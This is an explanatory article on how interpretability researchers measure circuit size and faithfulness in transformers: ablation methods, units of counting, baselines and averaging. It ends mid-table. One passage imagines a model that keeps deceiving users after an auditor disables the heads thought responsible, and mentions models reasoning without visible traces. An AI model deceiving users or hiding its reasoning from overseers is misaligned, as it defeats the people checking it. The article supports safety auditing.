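# Measuring how much of a neural network an explanation has to cite

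## Background: naming some parts of a model and leaving out the rest

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a very large calculation whose constants, the weights, are set by an automatic training process, so its builders know how it learned but not what it learned. Researchers who explain some behaviour of a network usually name a few of its parts, describe what each part does, and set the rest aside as irrelevant. How many parts the explanation has to cite matters, as does how much of the behaviour those parts account for. There are many ways to measure both, and they often give conflicting results.

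### The transformer as a graph

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities.

The usual way to draw what happens in between goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers; in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position by itself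 and transforms what is there. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so what moves up through the model is a running total, the residual stream. If one ignores a rescaling step between layers, the stream after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + [heads(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [heads(L) + MLP(L)]

where h(0) is the token's starting vector and heads(k) is the sum of what all the attention heads in layer k add. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, and the result is the logits.

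Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 takes in something from every component in the layers below, however far down. Draw a dot for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output forms part of another's input, and the transformer becomes a graph. The dots are its nodes and the arrows its edges. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, so 144 heads, and twelve MLP blocks. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, adds the token input and the logits to make 158 nodes, with roughly 32,000 edges among them. (The number is so high partly because each head has three separate inputs, and an edge into each one counts on its own.)

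### Mary, John and the drink

Much of this literature uses a task called indirect object identification, in which a model is given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains a good part of how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

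One simple way to solve the task is to find the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues attributed this method to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has come up before. Others use that signal to steer later heads' attention away from "John". The last heads, called name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

### Taking the rest away

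Those 26 heads are an example of a circuit, the set of components or edges that, according to an explanation, carries a behaviour. The testable part of this claim is that nothing outside the circuit matters to the behaviour. Researchers test it by ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing each component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with a value that should carry no relevant information. There are several ways to choose that value.

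Zero ablation uses zeros, so a name mover head, for example, adds nothing to the stream. But zero is an arbitrary choice, and later components may rely on the head's usual output as a sort of constant. Wang and colleagues suspected this and got noisy results with zero ablation. Mean ablation uses the average over a dataset. The name mover then adds its average output over many sentences with other names in them, which still conveys that a name belongs here, but not which one. Resampling ablation uses the value from another input, so the name mover adds what it would have added in, say, a sentence about Alice and Bob. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset and keep whatever is constant. However, mean ablation averages the activations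 and runs the model on the average, whereas resampling, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it, runs the model on many replacements and averages the effects.

The other input is usually a counterfactual input, a prompt of the same form with a different correct answer. For the sentence above, it could be "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The grammar, the shop and the giving are the same in both prompts, so parts of the model that handle them never show up as important. This is useful, but it also means that the choice of counterfactual determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss the options for this task in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Swapping Mary and John won't reveal a component that detects only that some name occurs twice, because that is true of both sentences. A replacement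 sentence with three different names would reveal it. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences of that kind.

Two more words need care. A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone. The 26 heads come close: with every other head mean-ablated, 87% of the logit difference remained. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. The MLP blocks above the first layer are necessary as a group, because GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues knocked all of them out. Knocking out any single one of them did little harm. (The 26-head circuit doesn't cite these blocks at all. The experimenters left them running, and so the figure of 26 omits machinery that the task needs.)

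Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. In an AND gate, a behaviour needs both part A and part B, so each is necessary but not sufficient. In an OR gate, either part is enough, so each is sufficient but not necessary, and an experimenter who removes them one at a time will conclude that both are useless. GPT-2 small has something like an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had seemed to contribute little to the output took over copying the name.

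That 5% is why someone checking a model for safety cares about what an explanation leaves out. Suppose an auditor found the heads responsible for a tendency to deceive users and switched them off, expecting the deception to stop. It would carry on nearly unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists verifying that a model lacks some capability among the jobs that most need a look inside the model, since tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. It also warns that it is hard to tell whether a discovered mechanism is the whole story or one of several working jointly. The need to look inside is growing, because one of Anthropic's latest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*,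 and this leaves less for a human overseer to read. The same post says the team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. If the field is moving the same way, safety staff will be working with partial explanations for some time and will want to know how much those explanations leave out.

### Behaviour kept against parts cited

An explanation that cites every head, every MLP block and every edge leaves nothing out, but it is worthless because it just repeats the model. Miller and colleagues note that the entire network trivially scores best on any test of whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour and includes all the relevant parts. At the other extreme, an explanation that cites nothing is the smallest possible. So neither an explanation's size nor the share of behaviour it reproduces is very informative on its own.

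A circuit's size and the behaviour it preserves belong on one chart. The horizontal axis shows the number of parts cited, from none to all. The vertical axis shows the share of the behaviour that the model keeps when everything else is ablated, scaled so that the fully ablated model scores 0% and the intact model 100%. Each circuit is a point on the chart, and a method that proposes a circuit at every size produces a curve from the bottom left corner to the top right.

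Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured such curves for the Mary-and-John task on two copies of GPT-2 small. One copy had further ordinary training, and the other had the same amount of adversarial training, in which an algorithm slightly distorts the model's inputs to cause as many errors as possible. Both copies still got over 99% of the sentences right. The graph has 32,491 edges in this count.

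| Share of behaviour kept | Edges needed, ordinary copy | Edges needed, adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

For the ordinary copy, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, with about 3% of the edges reproducing 85% of the behaviour and about half the graph needed to reach 95%. The two copies' curves also cross. The ordinary copy has the smaller circuit at 70%, but the adversarially trained copy has the smaller one at 95%, by a factor of eight. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a circuit. Each reported size is the upper end of a range because Elimadi tried only a coarse grid of sizes, but the reversal at 95% is too large to be due to the grid.

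These curves depend on the search method as much as on the model. Elimadi ranked the edges by estimated importance and kept the highest-ranked ones, but a different set of 1,000 edges might do better. Finding the best set of every size would mean trying every subset, and Senthil Kumar (2026) points out in *Circuit Condensation* that 13 edges have 8,192 subsets and 400 edges have 2^400. Most published circuits therefore give an upper bound on the size needed, and a smaller circuit may exist. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

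The curve need not climb steadily either. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the score of the right answer, "Mary", and a circuit that omits them can keep more than 100% of the logit difference. The shape also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Senthil Kumar tracked accuracy while removing edges and describes a curve that stays flat for a long stretch and then drops sharply. This is to be expected, because accuracy counts a sentence as correct while "Mary" is ahead by any margin, so the logit difference can shrink a lot before the answer counts as wrong.

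### What the measures do with the curve

Many measures of explanation size or coverage pick a single point on this chart. Wang and colleagues' result is the point at 26 heads and 87%. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for the behaviour and report the smallest set of heads that clears it, which is three for this task in GPT-2 small. The counts differ because the two papers use different tests. He, Wu and colleagues take the heads' activations from a second sentence, insert them into an otherwise normal run of the model, and check whether the output switches to the second sentence's answer. The activations of a few late heads can already contain that answer, so the set doesn't need to include the earlier heads that computed it. Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside their circuit, so the circuit had to include those earlier heads.

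Other measures summarise the whole curve. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, computes the area under the curve and the area between the curve and the 100% line. The remaining measures change the axes. Size can be the number of bits needed to write down the explanation, or the length of a proof. The vertical axis can be how closely the model's full range of predictions is preserved, or how much performance someone can guarantee.

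Whatever the axes, a bad explanation may score well. Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while their fuller circuit came within 0.46, so the explanation that omits more looks better on this measure alone. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out more generally that many different circuits can reach the same share of behaviour. A circuit may also explain little even if removing it does real damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating random components of the same number and type, but ablating a different task's circuit reduced it almost as much. The average difference was 0.7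 percentage points with one of their two search methods and 5.4 with the other.

A circuit's size, whether given as a count or a share of components, may also not mean the same thing in a small model as in a large one. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, while Qwen3 4B, one of Li and Subramani's models, has 1,188. A circuit of 10% is about 16 components in GPT-2 small and 119 in Qwen3 4B, and a circuit of 26 components is about 17% of GPT-2 small and 2% of Qwen3 4B. It isn't obvious which measure, if either, indicates how hard the two models are to explain. Circuit size can also differ between models of equal size. He and colleagues ran their test on five more models with GPT-2 small's architecture, which differed from one another only in the random seed used in training. All six models did the task with at least 98.9% accuracy, but each of the five needed two heads where GPT-2 small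 needed three, so a difference of one head between a small model and a large one could easily have nothing to do with size.

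## Counting parts: what is a unit, and what is the total

A count of parts can change several hundredfold for the same model, prompt and prediction, depending on the choice of unit, such as a head or a neuron, and the total used for comparison. It also depends on whether we count the parts that contribute most to the prediction or the parts that can produce it by themselves, which are often different.

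### Heads, edges and neurons

Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small and Khadka about 32,000, although both start from the same heads and MLP blocks. Khadka's graph has separate edges into each head's query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies from there. An attention layer with twelve heads therefore has 36 places where an edge can end. Senthil Kumar's total matches a graph in which all twelve heads share a single input.

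The arithmetic is short. The heads in layer k can receive something from the token input and from the 13 components in each layer below, which makes 1 + 13(k − 1) sources. Over twelve layers that adds up to 870. Each MLP block can also receive from the twelve heads in its own layer, which brings the total for MLP blocks to 1,014, and the logits receive from all 157 earlier nodes. So the two totals are

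shared input: 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 2,041

separate inputs: 36 × 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

An edge into an attention layer of the smaller graph therefore stands for 36 edges of the larger one, while an edge into an MLP block stands for one. Senthil Kumar ran a standard search on the smaller graph for subject-verb agreement, a task in which the model has to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" and not "are". The search found a circuit of 240 edges, or 12% of the graph. In the larger graph, the same circuit would have 8,640 edges (27% of the graph) if all 240 led into attention layers, and 240 edges (less than 1%) if none did. Converting one figure into the other requires the list of edges.

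Neurons are a smaller unit than heads and blocks. An MLP block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number in the middle is a neuron, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. A head's output splits similarly into channels, 64 per head in GPT-2 small. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts neurons and channels together, since both are a single number that scales a fixed vector.

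| Unit | Total in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 |
| Edges, one shared attention input per layer | 2,041 |
| Edges, three inputs per head | 32,491 |
| Neurons | 36,864 |
| Neurons and attention channels | 46,080 |

Even within an MLP block, the size of a circuit depends on which numbers are counted as units. Earlier comparisons used the numbers in the block's final output to represent the model's own units, which need no additional training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead counted the neurons in the middle of the block, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons during training. Nothing comparable favors alignment with individual numbers in the output.

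### Learned features and the dictionary behind them

Many researchers distrust neurons as a unit because one neuron may fire for several unrelated things. A popular alternative is the learned feature, a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a long list of such directions, called its dictionary, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them.

Li and Subramani compared features with neurons in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over six tasks, a circuit had 226 features or 2,242 neurons, and removing either kind reduced the model's accuracy by about the same amount. Much of this tenfold difference in size may come from how they chose the circuits. For each prompt, they ranked the units by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. They selected neurons from all 239,616 in the model, which gave a circuit of about 24,000. They selected features only from the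 10,700 to 31,100 whose activation differed between the prompt and its counterfactual, which gave a circuit of about 1,100 to 3,100. This rule alone makes the feature circuit 8 to 22 times smaller than the neuron circuit.

A fairer test would measure how few units of each kind are needed to keep the same share of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, using four sentence templates for subject-verb agreement. They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, and mean-ablated the other units of that kind. They then measured, on 40 new pairs, how much of the logit difference between the singular and plural verb remained. When they ranked units with integrated gradients, a common way of estimating importance, it still took somewhat fewer features than neurons to preserve the behaviour. They then switched to RelP, which treats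 the model's nonlinear steps as linear when tracing influence backwards. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly the whole behaviour, and features no longer had an advantage. They left the attention heads intact throughout, so the count of 200 excludes them.

Features thus looked better partly because the neurons were poorly ranked. Li and Subramani's 226 and 2,242 also come from a method based on integrated gradients. Four templates about verbs are a narrow base for a general claim, but this is the better-designed comparison of size, and it gives little reason to expect a tenfold gap.

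Even if the gap were real, a count of 226 would leave out the dictionary, which has 425,984 features. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back, both 2,304 numbers long, so the dictionary holds nearly two billion numbers. Gemma-2-2B has 2.6 billion parameters. Anyone who accepts the 226 features as an explanation is relying on a second network about three quarters the size of the first. Oskin says he stays with neurons and channels because people who use a trained dictionary have to understand the dictionary as well.

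A dictionary doesn't rebuild activations perfectly, either. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the part it missed ranged from 6% of the variance in the first layer to 53% in one of the last. They added the missing part back as a fixed error term, which keeps the model's outputs unchanged. They left this term in place when they removed features, and didn't count it. Arora and colleagues included an error term in the circuit if it scored highly enough, and counted it as a single node, like any feature. Under both methods, a large amount of unexplained computation can add little or nothing to the count.

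Percentages are even less informative here than raw counts. The 226 features are 0.05% of their dictionary, but the same number would be 0.01% of a wider dictionary for the same model, which has 1,703,936 features. The people who train a dictionary choose its size, so the percentage depends on their choice as well as on the model.

### Pieces of the weights

Heads, neurons and features are all ways of dividing up activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead. They worked with a small language model of four layers and 67 million parameters, and wrote each of its weight matrices as a sum

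W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term in the sum is a parameter subcomponent. It responds to one direction in the matrix's input, v, and produces a multiple of one direction in the matrix's output, u. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, and training favours sums in which only a few terms matter on any one input. An extra component holds the difference between the original weights and the sum.

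In attention layers, a subcomponent typically spans several heads, so there is no fixed ratio between heads and subcomponents, as there is between a head and its 64 channels. An explanation that is small when measured in one unit may be large when measured in the other.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared subcomponents with transcoders, dictionaries that imitate what an MLP block computes. They report that subcomponents offer a better trade-off between how few units are active and how well the model's behaviour is preserved. But it is unclear how to count the units fairly. A transcoder feature covers a whole path through a block, from input to output. A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, and a block has at least two matrices, so the same path counts as one transcoder feature but at least two subcomponents. On the other hand, subcomponents also cover the attention layers, where transcoders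 are hard to apply, so a transcoder's total may be low simply because it leaves those layers out.

### Ninety percent of which total?

Settling on a unit doesn't settle the count, because some parts push towards a prediction and others push against it. Oskin gives every neuron and channel a contribution κ: how strongly it fires, multiplied by how far the vector it adds raises the predicted token's logit relative to the average token. These contributions sum to a net figure N, which is the logit (relative to that average) apart from the share that reaches the output straight from the input embeddings. He then sorts the contributions from largest to smallest and counts how many it takes to reach 90% of a total. There are three candidates for the total:

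net: κ₁ + … + κₙ ≥ 0.9 × N

positive-only: κ₁ + … + κₙ ≥ 0.9 × (the sum of all positive contributions)

absolute: |κ₁| + … + |κₙ| ≥ 0.9 × (the sum of all contributions with their signs dropped)

For the absolute count, the sorting ignores signs as well.

In a toy prediction, three parts contribute 5, 3 and 2, twenty more contribute +1 each, and another twenty contribute −1 each.

| Total | Its value | 90% of it | Parts needed |
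|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Positive-only | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| Absolute | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The three largest parts sum to 10, which is enough for the net count. On top of these three, the positive-only count requires 17 of the +1 parts, and the absolute count requires 35 of the small parts, of either sign.

The gap is far wider in a real network. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and examined 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. Out of 46,080 components, the median counts were 53 (net, about 0.1%), 11,974 (positive-only, 26%) and 23,971 (absolute, 52%). The counts differ this much because the negative contributions add up to about twenty times the net.

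Oskin argues that the cancelling mass can be left out. If the negative contributions were part of how the model decides, they should look different for a token it has just rejected. He collected a hundred pairs of positions in ordinary text that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, and examined the token that lost. The ratio of negative to positive contributions was 0.96 for that token, 0.97 for another token the model had merely considered, and 1.02 for a random token. Removing the eight components with the most negative contributions to the losing token raised its logit by only 0.3. About three quarters of both the positive and the negative mass was a constant that each component adds regardless of the text. These results suggest that the cancelling contributions are similar for every token and have little to do with which one the model predicts.

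The net count also depends little on the threshold. Raising it from 90% to 99% increases the count by only 16 to 25% in the models where Oskin tried this. His removal tests also favour keeping the sign of each contribution. Removing the 16 components with the largest net contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by 5.1 times as much as other logits moved on average. Removing the 16 with the largest absolute contributions lowered it by only 2.9 times as much, since that ranking includes components whose removal raises its logit.

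In the toy example, the net count credits the 5, the 3 and the 2 and treats the +1 parts as cancelled by the −1 parts, but the sum doesn't require that pairing. The twenty −1 parts could just as well cancel the 5, the 3, the 2 and ten of the +1 parts, leaving the other ten +1 parts to make up the total. The net count uses the pairing that credits the fewest parts because it starts from the largest contributions.

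The balance between positive and negative contributions also affects the logit. The negative contributions are twenty times the net, so a 5% drop in them would double N if nothing else changed. Other tokens seem to be subject to much the same cancellation, so their logits would rise too and the top token might stay the same. An explanation of why the model chose "Mary" over "John" can therefore reasonably leave out contributions that affect both similarly, but this doesn't mean the other 46,000 components make no difference to the logit.

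The net count also becomes meaningless when N is close to zero. With 29 parts of −1 in the toy example, N would be 1, and the part that contributes 5 would exceed the threshold five times over. Something similar happened in one of Oskin's training runs, where four attention channels in an early layer produced huge, nearly constant outputs at every position. The count for a prediction fell to one or two, although the model was otherwise as good as comparable models. When he subtracted each component's average output, the count went back up to 94. Another run, which had failed to train properly, gave a count of one. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who applied a net total layer by layer and found that their ranking of parts became no better than chance. A very small net count may therefore indicate a problem, and one should check it against the quality of the model and the effect of removing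 the parts.

This result also depends on the unit. If a head counts as one component instead of 64, its channels cancel among themselves before the count. The median net count then drops from 53 to 24, and attention's share of it rises from 27% to 45%.

### What carries a prediction, what breaks it and what produces it

The figure of 53 comes from adding up contributions in an ordinary run of the model, with nothing removed. This method counts only direct effects on the output, so it leaves out a neuron that affects the output only through other neurons, however much the prediction depends on it. Oskin traced the inputs of the 53 components, then the inputs of those inputs, and so on down to the bottom layer, and ended up with about 720 components, or 1.6% of the model.

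To find out which components a prediction depends on, he removed the largest contributor at the position where the model makes the prediction, then the largest two, then the largest three, until the top token changed. This took a median of 13 components. Removing the same number at random changed the prediction at most 5% of the time, even when that number was much larger, so the highest-ranked components clearly matter to the prediction.

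This doesn't show that each of the 13 is indispensable. Removing all of them at once changes the prediction, but removing a smaller set from elsewhere in the ranking might change it too. In a check on 39 predictions, 14 never changed, even after Oskin had removed every component on the list. The median excludes such cases, which presumably have the most widely distributed support, so 13 probably understates how many components a typical prediction can lose. The network also compensates for losses, much as GPT-2 small's backup heads do. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions.

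Oskin's last count is the number of components that can produce the prediction without the others. He kept a small set at the position, set every other neuron and channel there to zero, and let the kept components recompute their activations from what was left. His search starts from the set whose removal breaks the prediction. If the model doesn't produce the right token with only this set kept, the search finds the member that has lost most of its usual effect and restores the components that feed it. It repeats this until the model produces the token again, then removes every member the set doesn't need.

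The median result was eight components out of 46,080. One reason this is lower than the 53 is that the token only has to rank first, and zeroing the other components also removes support for its rivals. For 12% of predictions, the embedding of the current token produced the right token with no components kept. Oskin excluded those predictions and the ones on which his search ran out of time, which left 115 of 150. Eight random components did not produce the token on any of the 115. The eight largest contributors did so on only 7%, so the ranking behind the 53 is a poor guide to which components suffice.

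The search checks at every step whether the known token has come back, so it needs the answer in advance. It can therefore show that a sufficient set exists, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will do. The set is also not unique, so it would be a mistake to call it "the" mechanism. When Oskin started from random components instead, the search succeeded almost as often and found sets of about the same size, but a fifth of the time the two sets had no components in common.

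The number is fairly uncertain. A different search, which also replaced removed components with zeros, returned a median of 16 on a slightly different sample. Oskin reports that sufficiency results change severalfold depending on whether removed components are replaced with zeros, averages or values from another input, whereas results from tests of which components a prediction can't lose hardly change. The eight components are also only those at one position. The model processes all the earlier words as usual, and the attention channels in the set can draw on the results. In the Mary-and-John sentence, the model could detect the repeated "John" at an earlier position, where all 46,080 components are available, and this would add nothing to the count.

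### One prompt or a whole task

Oskin's three figures are for single predictions, whereas the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found are for a whole task. Converting counts for single predictions into a count for a task requires a rule for combining the sets of components. If 115 predictions need 8 components each, the total number of different components can range from 8, if all the sets are the same, to 920, if no two sets overlap. The actual total is probably nearer 920, because in the other models that Oskin examined, at least 79% of the components appeared in only one prediction's set.

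Li and Subramani avoid such a large total by including a unit in their task circuit only if it is among the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 prompts. For neurons in Gemma-2-2B, this reduces the count from about 24,000 for a single prompt to 2,242 for a whole task. Raising the requirement to three quarters of the prompts shrinks neuron circuits by another factor of five to ten. The task circuit is small because the prompts mostly use different neurons and the rule discards those they don't share, not because the task is simple.

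The test can discard features the model needs for the task. For indirect object identification in the same model, 256 features passed the test. When Li and Subramani removed all of them, the model still got every sentence right. When they instead removed each sentence's own top 10% of features, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary between sentences.

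Arora and colleagues instead average each unit's importance over all the training sentences and keep the units with the highest averages. They also treat the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes, whereas Li and Subramani add up its importance over all positions and count it once. A neuron that matters at three words of a prompt therefore counts as three parts for Arora and colleagues but one for Li and Subramani. Oskin counts it as one part if the last word is among the three, and otherwise doesn't count it.

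## Behaviour kept when everything else is removed

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their 26 heads is a faithfulness score, the share of a model's behaviour that survives the ablation of everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(model) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Four choices go into the score: the measure m, the values that replace the ablated activations, the baseline m(∅), and the way of averaging over prompts. Each can change the score a lot, and nobody can tell from the percentage alone what the choices were.

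### The baseline

Suppose an intact model puts the logit for "Mary" 4.0 above the logit for "John", and the circuit alone puts it 3.3 above. If the gap in the fully ablated model is 0.5, the score is

(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 80%

If the gap in the fully ablated model is −4.0, the score is

(3.3 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 91%

The circuit falls 0.7 short of the model in both cases, which is a fifth of the first range but less than a tenth of the second.

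Both baselines are realistic. If the replacement values are averages over sentences with three different names, little in the ablated model favours "Mary" or "John", and the gap is near zero. If they come from the same sentence with the two names swapped, the ablated model in effect processes the swapped sentence, and the gap favours "John" about as strongly as it originally favoured "Mary". Elimadi used swapped names for the curves of the two GPT-2 copies. Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline, which is equivalent to using a baseline of zero. A circuit that keeps 87% of the raw logit difference would score about 93.5% on Elimadi's scale, so the two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable.

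This doesn't make swapped names the easier test, because the example holds the circuit's 3.3 fixed, and in an experiment it would change with the replacement values. With swapped names, everything outside the circuit pushes towards "John", which the circuit has to overcome.

The formula also becomes unreliable when the model can barely do the task, because the denominator is then close to zero. GPT-2 small correctly answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, so its faithfulness score on them would mostly reflect noise. Mueller and colleagues say a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone analyses how it does it.

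### The measure and the average

A circuit can do well on one measure of behaviour and badly on another. Senthil Kumar fine-tuned copies of several models to shrink their circuits, then scored the resulting circuits. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 13 edges between whole attention and MLP blocks got 96% of the Mary-and-John sentences right but recovered only 58% of the logit difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, a 12-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement recovered 118% of the logit difference but chose the same verb form as the original model on only 76% of sentences.

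Both accuracy and the logit difference ignore what happens to the rest of the vocabulary. KL divergence covers all of it:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability under the circuit, and the sum runs over every token. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Senthil Kumar compared two Mary-and-John circuits that were both 95% accurate. One had 58 edges and a KL divergence of 0.056 from the original GPT-2 small, while the other had 256 edges and a divergence of 0.50. The smaller circuit had an advantage because the fine-tuning trained it to match the original model's distribution, but accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two circuits.

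The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then computed one percentage. Miller and colleagues tried computing a percentage for each sentence and averaging those, and got substantially higher scores. To see why, suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.4.

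average first: (3.0 + 0.4) / (4.0 + 0.1) = 83%

divide first: (75% + 400%) / 2 = 238%

Dividing before averaging lets sentences on which the model is nearly undecided dominate the result. A few of the real sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Averaging first avoids this, as Arora and colleagues do in their tests of neuron circuits. But a single average hides how much the sentences differ. For the 26-head circuit, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit did not match GPT-2 small on many individual sentences, although it did on average. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

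### Scores above 100%

A score above 100% means that the model favours the right answer more strongly with part of it ablated than intact. Ablating components that work against the answer, such as the heads that lower the score of "Mary", has this effect.

The replacement values can also raise the circuit's accuracy. In Senthil Kumar's agreement task, the circuits were slightly more accurate than the original models (a median of 77.7% against 76.4%), which Senthil Kumar attributes to the removal of distracting pathways. In "The key to the cabinets", the plural "cabinets" makes the model more likely to continue with "are". The counterfactual changes both nouns, giving something like "The keys to the cabinet". A connection that carried the misleading plural then carries a singular, so the ablation removes misleading information and also adds information that favours the correct "is".

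Whether 120% is a good score depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two goals. If they want the components that help the model do the task, a higher score is better. If they want every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful, 120% is as far off as 80%. An average close to 100% can also hide errors if the circuit overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

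### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then took Wang and colleagues' circuit, left it unchanged, and varied three parts of the test:

- They ablated either whole heads or single edges. Edge ablation can also cut a connection between two heads that are both in the circuit, if the explanation doesn't list that connection. It gave substantially higher scores.
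- They used either mean or resampling ablation. Resampling gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
- They ablated either at every word or only at the positions where the explanation says a component doesn't matter. Ablating at every word gave lower scores.

The circuit that had originally scored 87% scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, with single edges and specific positions, had a median well over 100%. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and it was higher for sentences that begin with the repeated name ("When John and Mary…") than for the other order. Circuits from two other studies, one on Python documentation and one on facts about athletes, were similarly sensitive.

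One example suggests that we can't say which of these scores is correct without specifying the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a short program, so its algorithm was known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses its input only to get each character's position in the sequence. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling ablation leaves this information unchanged, and the circuit can omit the edge into the head. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so the circuit has to include the edge. Earlier work had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one and concluded that three search algorithms, all based on resampling, failed to find it. All three scored perfectly when compared with the circuit that resampling requires.

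The replacement value is therefore part of the definition of the task. For the Mary-and-John sentences, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the machinery that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if it is meant to explain only how the model picks the name. They also argue that when an explanation names edges or positions, the test should ablate at that level of detail, but these recommendations leave some choices open.

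An experimenter can test a circuit by running the original sentence and ablating everything outside the circuit, or by running the counterfactual sentence and inserting the circuit's activations from the original one. A high score on the second test is weaker evidence that the circuit is enough by itself. The inserted activations already contain whatever the rest of the model contributed to them, so information from the original sentence can reach the output by routes that the circuit doesn't list.

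Newer circuits have the same problem. Senthil Kumar normally replaces the activation on a removed edge with its value on a counterfactual input, but retested some circuits using mean ablation instead. The task was to continue a Python docstring, the comment that describes a function, with the correct argument name out of four.

| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy under mean ablation |
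|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

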